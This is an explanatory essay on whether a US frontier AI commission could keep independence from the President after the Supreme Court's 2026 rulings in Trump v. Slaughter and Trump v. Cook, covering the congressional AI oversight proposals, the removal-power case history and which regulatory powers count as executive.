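# The independence of a US frontier AI commission after the Supreme Court's removal-power rulings

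## What is an independent commission, and why was one proposed for frontier AI?

An independent commission is a US federal agency led by several members who serve fixed terms, under rules that limit the President's control over it. Examples include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2023 two senators, with encouragement from executives at OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed an "independent oversight body" to license frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Congress has not created it, and probably could no longer do so in the traditional form, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, that the President may fire FTC commissioners at will.

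### Compute and the offices that oversee it

Much of the argument about regulating frontier AI concerns compute, the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run models. A model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, but hardware is harder to hide. Someone has to manufacture, ship and install the chips, only a few firms can design or make the best ones, and a large data centre is visible from the air. Officials can count chips, ask who bought them and stop them at a border. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, cited the chip supply chain and the small number of competitive GPUs (the type of processor that does most AI work) as reasons why the United States could set standards that other countries would have to work with, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the session.

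Lawmakers can also write an amount of compute into a statute. According to the official U.S. Senate record, Altman told the same senators that the easiest way to decide which models need a licence would be a threshold for the compute that goes into them. The threshold would have to change as algorithms improved, and Altman would have preferred a test of what a model can do, such as help create a novel biological agent, which would be more accurate but harder to draft.

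Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, disputes that they give anyone control. Its chief scientist, William Dally, testified at a second hearing in September 2023 that "no nation, and certainly no company, controls a chokepoint to AI development" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2025). Nvidia had a commercial interest in that answer, since export controls cost it sales. Dally also acknowledged that American computing platforms might currently be the most efficient and the easiest to use, and export controls exploit that advantage.

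Two offices in the Commerce Department now come closest to being a federal regulator of frontier AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, including those on sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests frontier models. Both are under the Secretary of Commerce, whom the President can fire without cause.

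That chain of command matters in practice. In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, the Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026) describes an order that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, three days after it launched its most capable models to date. The order required Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals worldwide, and the company could comply only by cutting off every user. Anthropic said the order did not detail the security concern behind it.

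### The parts of a commission

The Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023, a bill from Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch to regulate large online platforms, closely follows the classic design. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Bennet (2024), the President would appoint five commissioners to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. No more than three could belong to the same party, and the bill includes qualifications for commissioners and protections against conflicts of interest.

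Because several members vote, no single appointee can reverse the agency's policy. Commissions usually stagger terms so that seats open one at a time. If one term on a five-member commission ends each year, a new President who waits for terms to expire will not have named a majority until the third year. The party cap guarantees that some members come from outside the President's party, though the President's party normally holds a bare majority. Senate confirmation gives a second institution a say in who serves.

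The remaining part is for-cause removal protection, a rule in the statute that the President may fire a member only for stated reasons. The usual wording is "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A vote that the President dislikes is not one of these reasons, but it would be enough under the alternative, at-will removal. Staggered terms depend heavily on for-cause protection, because without it the President can empty the seats before the terms end.

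In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners in this way, reasoning that their work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and therefore not part of the executive power the Constitution gives the President. Courts later applied the decision broadly to other multimember boards, and dozens of agencies came to have removal rules like the FTC's.

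### Independent of whom?

People who call for an "independent" AI regulator can mean independence from the President, from Congress or from the industry it regulates, and the tools for each are different.

Independence from the President means that the White House cannot decide a licence application by threatening to fire the people who rule on it. This independence comes mainly from for-cause protection, supported by fixed terms and the party cap. It allows an agency to refuse a licence to a company the President favours or grant one to a company the President is trying to punish.

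Few American regulators have much independence from Congress. Congress writes an agency's statute and usually sets its budget. It can also take back the agency's powers, break it up or abolish it, as the Congressional Research Service points out. If the statute sets a quorum (a minimum number of sitting members for the agency to act), the Senate can stall the agency by refusing to confirm nominees. An agency with its own income, such as the Federal Reserve, avoids the annual budget fight but is still subject to the other controls. Members of every classic commission need Senate confirmation, which restrains the President but also ties the commission more closely to Congress.

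Independence from industry is the hardest to write into law. An agency can come to serve the companies it is supposed to police, a problem known as regulatory capture. Removal protection doesn't directly prevent capture and can make it worse, because a captured commissioner with secure tenure is hard to remove. The usual remedies are conflict-of-interest rules, limits on moving between the agency and the companies, and a staff skilled enough to check the companies' claims. Frontier AI is a difficult case because a few firms hold so much of the expertise. When Senator John Kennedy asked at the May 2023 hearing whether anyone was qualified to administer licensing rules, OpenAI's Sam Altman offered to send recommendations.

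### The proposals of 2023

The idea of a federal AI licensing agency took hold in Congress at that hearing. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Altman agreed that AI tools should need licences too. He proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Experts from outside both the company and the agency would audit the results. Altman wanted these rules mainly for more powerful future systems, and conceded that the models of 2023 did not need them.

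The other supporters did not all want the same kind of institution. Welch, who was about to reintroduce the platform commission bill, wanted an independent commission and cited the ones Congress had set up to deal with the railroads and Wall Street. Gary Marcus, a professor and a critic of the AI companies, told Senator Dick Durbin that the country probably needed a "cabinet level organization", according to the Tech Policy Press transcript. A cabinet department has about as little independence from the President as an agency can have. Marcus cited the number of risks, the technical expertise they call for and the need to coordinate the government's response, none of which requires independence from the President.

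IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted existing regulators to police AI in their own fields. Under questioning, she agreed with Senator Chris Coons that those regulators lacked resources and legal powers, and she later told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialised monitoring agency. Senator Josh Hawley was also sceptical of a new agency. He said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and that it might be better to let people harmed by AI sue the companies.

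Four months later, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal published a framework that combined the two ideas. The one-page text, released by Blumenthal's office, calls for a licensing regime under an "independent oversight body". Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with this body. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and it would track AI's effects on employment and keep a public database of models and incidents. The framework also includes Hawley's idea of lawsuits, in the form of private rights of action.

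Chips fall outside the licensing scheme, under a separate recommendation that Congress use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. Since the Commerce Department already ran the export controls through BIS, it would probably have kept responsibility for chips while an independent body oversaw models.

The word "independent" means less in this text than it might seem to. The framework does not set the number of members, their terms, a limit on members from one party or a rule for removing them, and it does not mention the President. Its one concrete safeguard is strong conflict-of-interest rules for staff, meant to limit industry capture and the revolving door. Wilf-Townsend, writing after the order to Anthropic, presents the framework as an example of how an independent agency can answer the danger of direct political control.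 That is a fair account of what such a body could have done in 2026, but that danger does not appear in the 2023 text.

The senators' written arguments for a commission were mostly about expertise and speed. Blumenthal wanted a body with AI expertise that could work alongside other agencies, and feared repeating the experience of social media, where Congress had waited too long. He also hoped for a bill by the end of that year (Office of Senator Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). Welch complained that Congress could not keep up with technology at all. A one-page brief from the Office of Senator Bennet (2024) made a similar case for the platform commission, arguing that the FTC and the Justice Department lacked expert staff, had the whole economy to watch and had only reacted to problems after the fact. A rival bill also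 proposed a commission, which would share jurisdiction with the FTC and the Justice Department (Office of Senator Warren, *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech*, 2023). Lenhart (2023), in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, treated it as a licensing agency whose reach would extend to AI.

A new agency does not automatically have expertise. Blumenthal told the witnesses in May that Congress could create ten agencies, but without money and scientists "you guys will run circles around them".

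Microsoft endorsed the framework within days. Its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in September, "Let's have an agency that is independent." His written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), went further on compute than the senators had. It proposed that AI systems controlling critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, should run only in licensed data centres, so that operators could still shut a system down if its own safety brake failed. Cloud companies would have to know who was using highly capable models on their machines, much as banks must identify their customers. Developers of those models would have to use licensed clouds.

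The industry's support deserves some caution, because a licence would burden Microsoft, one of the world's largest cloud operators, less than a small competitor. When Welch asked the witnesses in May about the risks of an agency, Altman warned of rules that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one could not. Marcus added that such rules might keep small firms out while changing little else. Nvidia was less supportive than Microsoft. Dally accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors could face stricter licensing, but he did not ask for a new agency.

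### The plan to keep oversight inside Commerce

In December 2024, a bipartisan group of five senators led by Mitt Romney instead proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office within the Commerce Department. Under their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a single Under Secretary, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would have run the office. The bill sets no fixed term for this official and gives no protection from removal.

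The office would have overseen both hardware and models. Its main threshold for a model was a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and the model also had to be either broadly capable or built for a sensitive field such as biology or cyber operations. Owners of data centres with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second would have had to report each centre's location and ownership. A data centre of that size running at full capacity would reach the training threshold in just under twelve days. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, beneficial owners and intended place of use.

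Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to test it for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and submit the results. The Under Secretary could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit the release. The developer could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who could confirm or change the decision "as the Secretary considers appropriate". Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

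The sponsors wanted speed and coordination on national security, and independence from the President would have hindered both. In their press release, carried by Capitol Releases, they worried that terrorists or foreign adversaries could use frontier AI to cause widespread harm. Under the bill, the office would have had to work with BIS, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and several others, each of which would have lent it staff. The bill added no conflict-of-interest rules to those that already bind federal employees. To address the shortage of expertise, it would have let the Under Secretary hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules on appointment and pay.

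The Romney bill, unlike the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, would have had one office review chip sales, data centres and finished models. But it would also have given a member of the President's cabinet the final decision on every appeal, with no published standard to limit that decision.

Neither plan became law. The AGORA database of AI legislation lists the Romney bill as defunct in its entry *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put advanced models through a federal safety evaluation before selling them, as reported in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). This time their bill would give the job of producing evidence for future regulation to an existing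 department, the Department of Energy, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. The President can fire the Secretary of Energy at will.

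## What did the Supreme Court decide about firing commissioners?

The Constitution has only one explicit procedure for removing officials, impeachment by Congress. It gives "the executive Power" to a President, but it has no clause on whether the President may fire the people who help carry out the laws. Politicians and judges have argued over this question since 1789, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court settled most of it in the President's favour in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion and Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent each include a long history of the dispute, and the two histories disagree from the first episode onward.

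### The removal cases before 2025

In 1789 the First Congress set up the departments of Foreign Affairs, War and the Treasury, and the House of Representatives spent days debating how a department head could be dismissed. Some members thought the Senate had to consent to a dismissal, since it had consented to the appointment. Others thought Congress could choose any arrangement it liked. James Madison argued that dismissal was part of the executive power, which Congress had "no right to diminish or modify". His side persuaded the House to delete a clause making the Secretary of Foreign Affairs "removable by the President", because those words might suggest that Congress was granting the power, and to replace it with one that implied he already had it. The Decision of 1789, as lawyers call it, established that the President could dismiss a department head without the Senate's consent, but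 the House never voted on whether Congress could limit the President's reasons for doing so.

The Court gave its first major ruling on the subject in *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Woodrow Wilson had fired the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft's opinion for the Court held the law invalid. Taft reasoned that a President cannot execute the laws alone, so he must be able to choose helpers and remove those he can no longer answer for. *Myers* barred Congress from giving itself a role in dismissals. Taft's language also implied that Congress could not restrict dismissals at all, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the case did not involve a for-cause rule.

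*Humphrey's Executor* (1935) held that Congress could bar the president from firing FTC commissioners without cause. William Humphrey, a combative conservative, was two years into a seven-year term on the FTC when Franklin Roosevelt, who wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal, fired him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay and won a unanimous ruling. The Court kept the *Myers* rule, which let the president fire officers at will, for "purely executive" officers such as postmasters, but made an exception for the FTC because its work was quasi-legislative and quasi-judicial. In 1958 it applied the same reasoning to a body that settled claims from the Second World War. The weak point was the Court's assertion that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power", although the commission was already investigating companies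 and bringing charges against them.

In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) the Court upheld for-cause protection for an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated alleged crimes by senior officials. Prosecution is plainly executive work, so the Court could not rely on the old categories. It asked instead whether the restriction kept the President from doing his constitutional job, and decided by seven votes to one that it did not. In a footnote the Court conceded that even the FTC of 1935 had powers that would now count as executive, "at least to some degree". Roberts treats the footnote as an admission that *Humphrey's* failed its own test. Sotomayor takes *Morrison* to show that removal protection could be valid despite that admission. Her reading fits the result better, since the Court did uphold the restriction. But the independent counsel was an inferior officer, one supervised by another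 officer, and the footnote took away the main reason *Humphrey's* had given for protecting commissioners.

In two later cases, the Court declined to extend the doctrine. *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) concerned a board that oversees company auditors under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its members had for-cause protection, and the Court assumed that the SEC commissioners above them had it too. The Court allowed one layer of protection but not two. *Seila Law* (2020) concerned the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a single director with for-cause protection. The Court struck that protection down and made at-will removal the general rule, with exceptions for multimember expert agencies without substantial executive power and for inferior officers with limited duties and no role in making policy.

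Yet in the same case Roberts, writing for three Justices, suggested that Congress could solve the problem by turning the Bureau into a multimember agency. Four other Justices would have upheld the single director's protection from removal. Senators who proposed an independent AI body in 2023 therefore had good reason to think the commission form was still lawful.

### The firings of 2025

After returning to office in January 2025, President Donald Trump fired dozens of officials who had statutory job protections, arguing that those protections were unconstitutional. Members of at least eight agencies sued. When lower courts reinstated some of them, the administration asked the Supreme Court for stays, which suspend a ruling during an appeal.

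The Supreme Court granted a stay in *Trump v. Wilcox* on May 22, 2025. The two-page order allowed the President to keep out of office a member of the National Labor Relations Board and a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' complaints. The majority thought both boards probably exercised "considerable executive power". It also judged that letting a dismissed officer keep using that power would harm the government more than a wrongful dismissal would harm the officer. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, objected that the majority had not mentioned *Humphrey's Executor*, and counted 14 Presidents who had lived with restrictions on removal since 1935.

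Two months later, the Supreme Court extended this result to the Consumer Product Safety Commission in *Trump v. Boyle* (2025). The majority acknowledged that its interim orders do not settle the law, but it expected lower courts to take account of them in similar cases. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wanted the Court to take up the underlying question immediately, because only the Court can overrule its own precedent and delay left the law uncertain.

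Meanwhile, the FTC's own case was moving through the courts. By March 2025, the former chair's resignation had left the commission with two Democrats and two Republicans. Trump then fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He had nominated Slaughter himself in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that Article II let him remove them. He did not accuse either of anything the statute lists as grounds for removal. Both sued, but Bedoya later resigned from the commission for financial reasons, according to SCOTUSblog.

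On July 17 Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington ordered Slaughter's reinstatement. A week later, in the *Order denying defendants motion for stay pending appeal* (2025), she refused to suspend that ruling unless the Supreme Court expressly overruled *Humphrey's*. The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, agreed by two votes to one on September 2. The majority in *Slaughter v. Trump* (2025) counted five times that the Supreme Court had declined to reconsider the precedent.

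The Supreme Court's decision did not depend on how much the FTC's powers had grown since *Humphrey's*. The government had argued that the agency had grown too powerful for *Humphrey's* to cover it. The D.C. Circuit replied that the FTC of 1935 could already open investigations, issue subpoenas, bring complaints, order companies to stop a practice and write rules. The main addition was the power to seek civil penalties, which the FTC can do only in court, after the Justice Department has declined to bring the case. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) describes a larger change, from an agency that mainly issued cease-and-desist orders to one that makes substantive rules, files lawsuits and imposes penalties.

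The government argued in its application, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025), that *Wilcox* and *Boyle* already decided the case. Roberts suspended the reinstatement on September 8 (*Trump v. Slaughter*, Roberts 2025). Two weeks later the full Court also suspended it and took the case before the appeals court had finished with it (*Trump v. Slaughter*, Supreme Court 2025). The Court asked the parties whether it should overrule *Humphrey's*, and whether a federal court can prevent someone's removal from office at all. The final decision depended on the first question. Until then, the President could in practice fire commissioners at the agency *Humphrey's* concerned, even though *Humphrey's* was still formally the law.

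### The majority's argument

The Court heard the case in December 2025 and ruled 6–3 for the President on June 29, 2026. Roberts starts from the text of Article II, which gives the executive power to one person. The framers chose this deliberately, at a time when most states had weak governors who shared power with a council. Alexander Hamilton warned that when several people are in charge, the public cannot tell whom to blame. The President needs other officials to help carry out the laws, but the power they use is still his. If they could stay in office against his wishes, they could use that power to defeat his policies, and voters would have nobody to hold responsible. Roberts concludes that the President must be able to remove them at will.

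Roberts uses history to support this reading. In his account, the First Congress adopted Madison's whole theory in 1789, early Presidents of all political persuasions followed it, and *Myers* made it law. He first reads *Humphrey's* as narrowly as he can, as protecting only an agency that exercises no executive power. Since 1935 the Court had classified one function after another as executive, including lawsuits to enforce the law (1976) and rules that agencies make under authority from Congress (1983). By that measure, the FTC had never qualified for that protection. He then adds, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it."

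Courts usually need a special reason to abandon a precedent. Roberts considers the quality of its reasoning, its fit with other cases, how easily judges can apply it and how much people have relied on it, and finds that all four factors count against *Humphrey's*. To show that it is hard to apply, he cites lower-court judges who disagreed about whether it covered all multimember agencies, only those with a balance between the political parties, or only those that closely resembled the FTC of 1935.

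With the precedent gone, Roberts thought the FTC was "not a close case", because three of its powers were executive:

- **Binding rules.** The FTC decides what counts as an "unfair or deceptive" business practice, and when a website needs a parent's consent to collect a child's data.
- **In-house adjudication.** It investigates companies and judges them in its own proceedings. A company may have to obey its order, or risk a fine, before any court has heard the case.
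- **Suits in federal court.** It sues on behalf of the United States and chooses which remedy to ask for. In 2025 it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon.

Roberts treats each of the three powers as executive, so an agency would probably not need all of them to come under the rule. Under his general test, an agency exercises executive power whenever it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. The oversight body in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework of 2023, which would have licensed and audited AI developers, would almost certainly meet that test. Having only modest powers would not exempt such a body from the rule, because in the majority's view the FTC was exercising executive power even in 1935.

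The Supreme Court did not define the outer limits of executive power. Its ruling did not cover certain specialised courts or the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection from removal in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day.

### The dissent and the majority's replies

Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, argues that the Constitution lets Congress and the President decide whether to limit the firing of commissioners. The English Parliament often restricted the Crown's power to dismiss officials, so the framers' phrase "executive power" did not obviously include an unlimited right to dismiss them. Hamilton, whom the majority cites in support of a strong single President, also wrote in *The Federalist* that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint" officers. In 1790 Congress put the Vice President and the Chief Justice on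 a commission that managed the national debt, and the President could not remove either of them from their main office.

Roberts answers each of the American examples. He argues that Hamilton may have meant "replace" when he wrote "displace", and that by 1793 Hamilton was describing removal as part of the executive power. He also argues that the President could have removed the Vice President and the Chief Justice from the debt commission without affecting their other jobs. Sotomayor replies that there is no evidence that any President ever did so.

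The justices disagree most sharply about 1789. Sotomayor says the House decided only that the Senate had no part in dismissals, and that nearly every scholar agrees, including Saikrishna Prakash, whose later work the majority cites. She is probably right about what the House voted on. Roberts's answer relies more on logic than on the record of the vote. If the Constitution itself makes removal part of the executive power, Congress cannot limit it, just as it cannot limit the pardon power. The two sides differ on whether Congress can regulate a power that belongs to the President by default.

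The dissent has strong evidence about later practice. Congress gave for-cause protection to the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, and more than a dozen Presidents later accepted similar arrangements. Roberts replies that long use cannot make an unconstitutional device lawful. His example is the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a new law. Congress had written nearly 300 of these vetoes into statutes before the Court struck them down in 1983. Sotomayor points out that the 1983 ruling enforced explicit constitutional rules on how a bill becomes law, and that no comparable clause mentions the President's power to fire.

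Congress had also relied on *Humphrey's*. Within weeks of that decision, the House amended the National Labor Relations Board bill to protect the board's members, citing the case as its reason. Sotomayor calls the new ruling a "bait and switch" on lawmakers who had followed the Court's advice. She adds that a President can now get around a limit on how many members come from one party by firing everyone from the other. By the day of the new ruling, the FTC had only two commissioners left.

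Roberts does not think this kind of reliance deserves protection, because Congress was relying on power that did not belong to it. He also doubts that such agencies were ever free of politics. He argues that insulating an agency from the President tends to strengthen Congress's control over it, and quotes an article Kagan wrote before she joined the Court.

Finally, the dissenters object that the majority does not explain how far its theory extends. Inferior officers and many civil servants also use some executive power, and since 1886 the Court has let Congress protect some of them from dismissal. If accountability must run in an unbroken chain from the lowest officer to the President, it is hard to see why those protections should survive. At oral argument the government did not deny that its reasoning extended to inferior officers. Protecting staff could matter as much to an AI regulator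 as protecting commissioners, because the engineers who test a model would have less reason to report an unwelcome result if the White House could fire them for it.

The majority answers that only the FTC was before it, and that the other side has no workable limit either. Slaughter had proposed that courts uphold any "reasonable" restriction. Roberts argues that this test would let Congress remove the Commerce Department and most of the Justice Department from the President's control. Sotomayor replies that nothing of the kind happened in 90 years under *Humphrey's*, and that the Court could have stepped in if it had. Roberts has a fair point that "reasonable" is vague, but Congress and the agencies now have to work under the majority's rule and answer the questions it left open.

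### Gorsuch's warning

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority and wrote separately about a consequence that the main opinion does not address. Congress let independent agencies enforce laws, write rules with the force of law, some of them backed by criminal penalties, and decide disputes that would otherwise go to a judge and jury. Gorsuch thinks Congress might well have given the agencies less power if it had known that the President would control them. The President now controls the agencies, including their legislative and judicial powers.

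Gorsuch worries more about the agencies' combined power than about any single agency. A business out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, but it might not if the FTC then banned one of its practices, the workplace-safety agency brought an in-house case and the SEC announced a new crime. An AI developer would be similarly exposed if the same President controlled its model licences, its chip supply and the FTC's inquiries into its products.

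Congress would struggle to take these powers back. It delegated them by simple majorities, but a President could veto any bill to reclaim them, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Gorsuch therefore wants the courts to enforce stricter limits on how much power Congress can hand to an agency. If other Justices agree, an AI commission could lose part of its authority as well as its independence.

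He also notes that some agencies, including the SEC, never had statutory removal protection and were independent by custom "until today". An AI bill that omitted removal protection and trusted Presidents to respect tradition would probably not protect the commission's independence any better.

### What happens to the rest of the law

When a court finds one clause of a statute unconstitutional, it has to decide whether the rest stays in force. Lawyers call this question severability, and the answer depends largely on what Congress would have wanted. If Congress would have preferred no agency to one whose members the President can fire, the court should strike down the whole scheme.

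The dissent quoted a historian of the commissions who found that nobody in Congress had ever proposed creating the FTC without independence. Roberts replies in the third footnote of his opinion that such evidence is relevant only to severability, which was not before the Court. He adds that in earlier cases the Justices struck only the invalid removal clause and left the rest of the law in place. That is how the auditing board survived *Free Enterprise Fund* and the consumer bureau survived *Seila Law*, where seven Justices, including Kagan and Sotomayor, agreed that the removal clause was severable. Roberts invites the dissenters to argue for a different approach in a future case but gives them little reason to expect success.

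Sotomayor suggests that if the FTC has acquired too many executive powers, the Court could instead strike the newer ones and keep the commissioners' protection from removal. The Court did something similar in 2021, when it fixed a defect in the appointment of patent judges by changing their powers. Under this approach, members of an AI commission would be independent and could study and report on frontier models, but perhaps not license them. The majority did not adopt the idea, which would be hard to reconcile with the view that the FTC was executive even in 1935.

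If Congress now created a frontier AI commission with for-cause protection, a court would therefore probably strike only that clause. The commission would then keep its licensing powers, and the President could fire its members at will. The argument that Congress would not have wanted such a commission is weaker for a new law than for an old one, because anyone who voted for the bill after June 2026 would have known that the clause was likely to fail. Congress could try to prevent this outcome by writing into the statute that the commission loses its powers if a court strikes the protection. Otherwise, a law meant to keep AI licensing at a distance from the White House could give the President control of it.

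## Could a frontier AI commission fit one of the exceptions?

The rule in *Trump v. Slaughter* applies to officials who exercise executive power, and Chief Justice Roberts left open whether a few kinds of office fall outside it. Lawmakers who want an independent AI regulator could try to design one that fits one of these possible exceptions. Suppose Congress created a five-member commission with fixed terms and for-cause removal protection, and gave it eight powers: publishing evaluations of frontier models, advising Congress, compelling data-centre owners to file reports, setting a binding compute threshold, licensing training runs above that threshold, ordering a developer to halt a run, imposing fines, and suing in federal court.

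If it were a single body, this commission would almost certainly lose its removal protection. At least five of its powers are executive, and one executive power is probably enough to lose the protection. But Congress could divide the powers among several bodies and try to protect some of those bodies.

### Sorting the eight powers

Roberts's opinion for the Supreme Court contrasts the FTC's three executive powers with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only help Congress to legislate. The contrast comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about the Federal Election Commission. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all of the opinion except the passage describing these possible exceptions, so five Justices support that passage. The three dissenters would presumably allow at least as much.

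| Power | Closest match in *Slaughter* | Is it executive? |
|---|---|---|
| Advising Congress | Agencies that help Congress with its own functions | No |
| Publishing model evaluations | "Informative" powers | Probably not, if developers cooperate voluntarily |
| Compelling data-centre reports | "Investigative" powers, but also the FTC's rules on what merging companies must disclose | Contested |
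| Setting a binding compute threshold | Rules with the force of law | Yes |
| Licensing large training runs | Carrying out a mandate from Congress against private parties | Yes |
| Ordering a halt | In-house orders that bind before a court has heard the case | Yes |
| Imposing fines | In-house enforcement | Yes |
| Suing | Lawsuits on behalf of the United States | Yes |

The power to sue is the easiest to classify, because *Buckley* had already treated the decision to go to court as executive. Roberts adds that Congress may not separate this power from the executive branch. A commission that imposed fines itself would go further than the FTC can.

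A licensing body applies a legal standard to a particular company and forbids it to act without permission, which is clearly carrying out a mandate against a private party. Roberts's examples don't include licensing, since the FTC doesn't license businesses. Justice Sotomayor's dissent lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Senator Graham held up as a model for AI in 2023, among the agencies that will now probably come under presidential control.

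It is hard to say whether a commission that compels reports could fit an exception, because Roberts's opinion supports both answers. The reference to investigative powers favors an exception, as does Congress's own ability to demand information from private companies when it is considering a law. But Roberts also quotes with approval a scholar's view that investigating is quintessentially executive, and he counts the FTC's rules on what information a company must provide when it wants to buy another as binding rules.

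A court would probably look at who chooses the questions and how the answers are used. If Congress listed the required facts in the statute, as the Romney bill of 2024 did with each data centre's location and ownership, and the commission collected the reports and published a summary, the commission would seem to be gathering information. If it could add questions, exempt some owners and use the answers to find developers who had broken the rules, it would be enforcing the law, and its members would probably lose their protection from removal.

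Publishing evaluations is safer, but work can be executive without being coercive. The postmaster in *Myers* coerced nobody, and even Slaughter's lawyer agreed that the postmaster's work was purely executive. A laboratory that tested models to help the Defense Department decide what to buy would be doing the executive branch's work, even if it did not coerce developers. The commission would have a better case if it tested models to tell Congress and the public what the models can do.

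### The Federal Reserve exception

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the most attractive precedent for an AI commission. It makes technical decisions with large economic effects, and its governors still have for-cause protection after *Trump v. Cook*. The case began in August 2025, when the head of the federal housing finance agency accused Lisa Cook, a governor, of mortgage fraud involving two loans from 2021, the year before she joined the Federal Reserve's board. Five days later, President Trump announced that he had fired her. No President had tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111-year history. A district court ordered that Cook keep her seat during her lawsuit, and the administration asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order.

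Legal summaries differ on how much *Trump v. Cook* decided. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Cook* (2026) describes a ruling that kept an injunction in place while the litigation continues. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) states a broader result in its title, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) also reads the case as holding the governors' protection constitutional. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* is more cautious, saying only that the decision "reinforces the possibility" of special treatment.

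The Supreme Court's opinion in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) supports the larger reading. Formally, the Court only refused, by five votes to four, to suspend the injunction, because the President had not given Cook notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. But when Thomas argued in dissent that the removal protection was unconstitutional, Roberts answered, "We disagree." In a footnote, Roberts described the Court as "upholding the constitutionality of the Federal Reserve as currently structured".

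Nobody had asked the Court to decide whether the protection was valid. The administration had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it was, so neither side briefed the question. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in her dissent that the Court should have left it alone, though she accepted that the majority "raises and settles the constitutional issue". Lower courts will almost certainly treat it as settled, but a future majority that wanted to narrow the exception could point out that no party had argued against the protection.

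The protection is worth having because Roberts held that courts can review whether the President had cause, and can keep a governor in office in the meantime. He did not fully define "cause", but he set a substantial threshold that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Without that threshold, a President could use any past misstep as a pretext, and governors would have that in mind when they voted. Trump can still try to remove Cook if he first gives her notice and a hearing. An AI commissioner with the same protection could vote against a licence for a well-connected company without much fear that someone would search their old mortgage documents for a reason to remove them.

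Roberts bases the exception on history. In 1791 the First Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States, whose directors answered only to private stockholders. Alexander Hamilton wanted this because he thought a bank under public direction would give in to "the temptations of momentary exigencies". The Second Bank followed in 1816, and the President appointed only five of its 25 directors. Roberts reads these arrangements as evidence that the founding generation thought monetary policy should be free of political interference. He argues that the Federal Reserve does not have to match the early banks in detail, as long as it is consistent with that principle.

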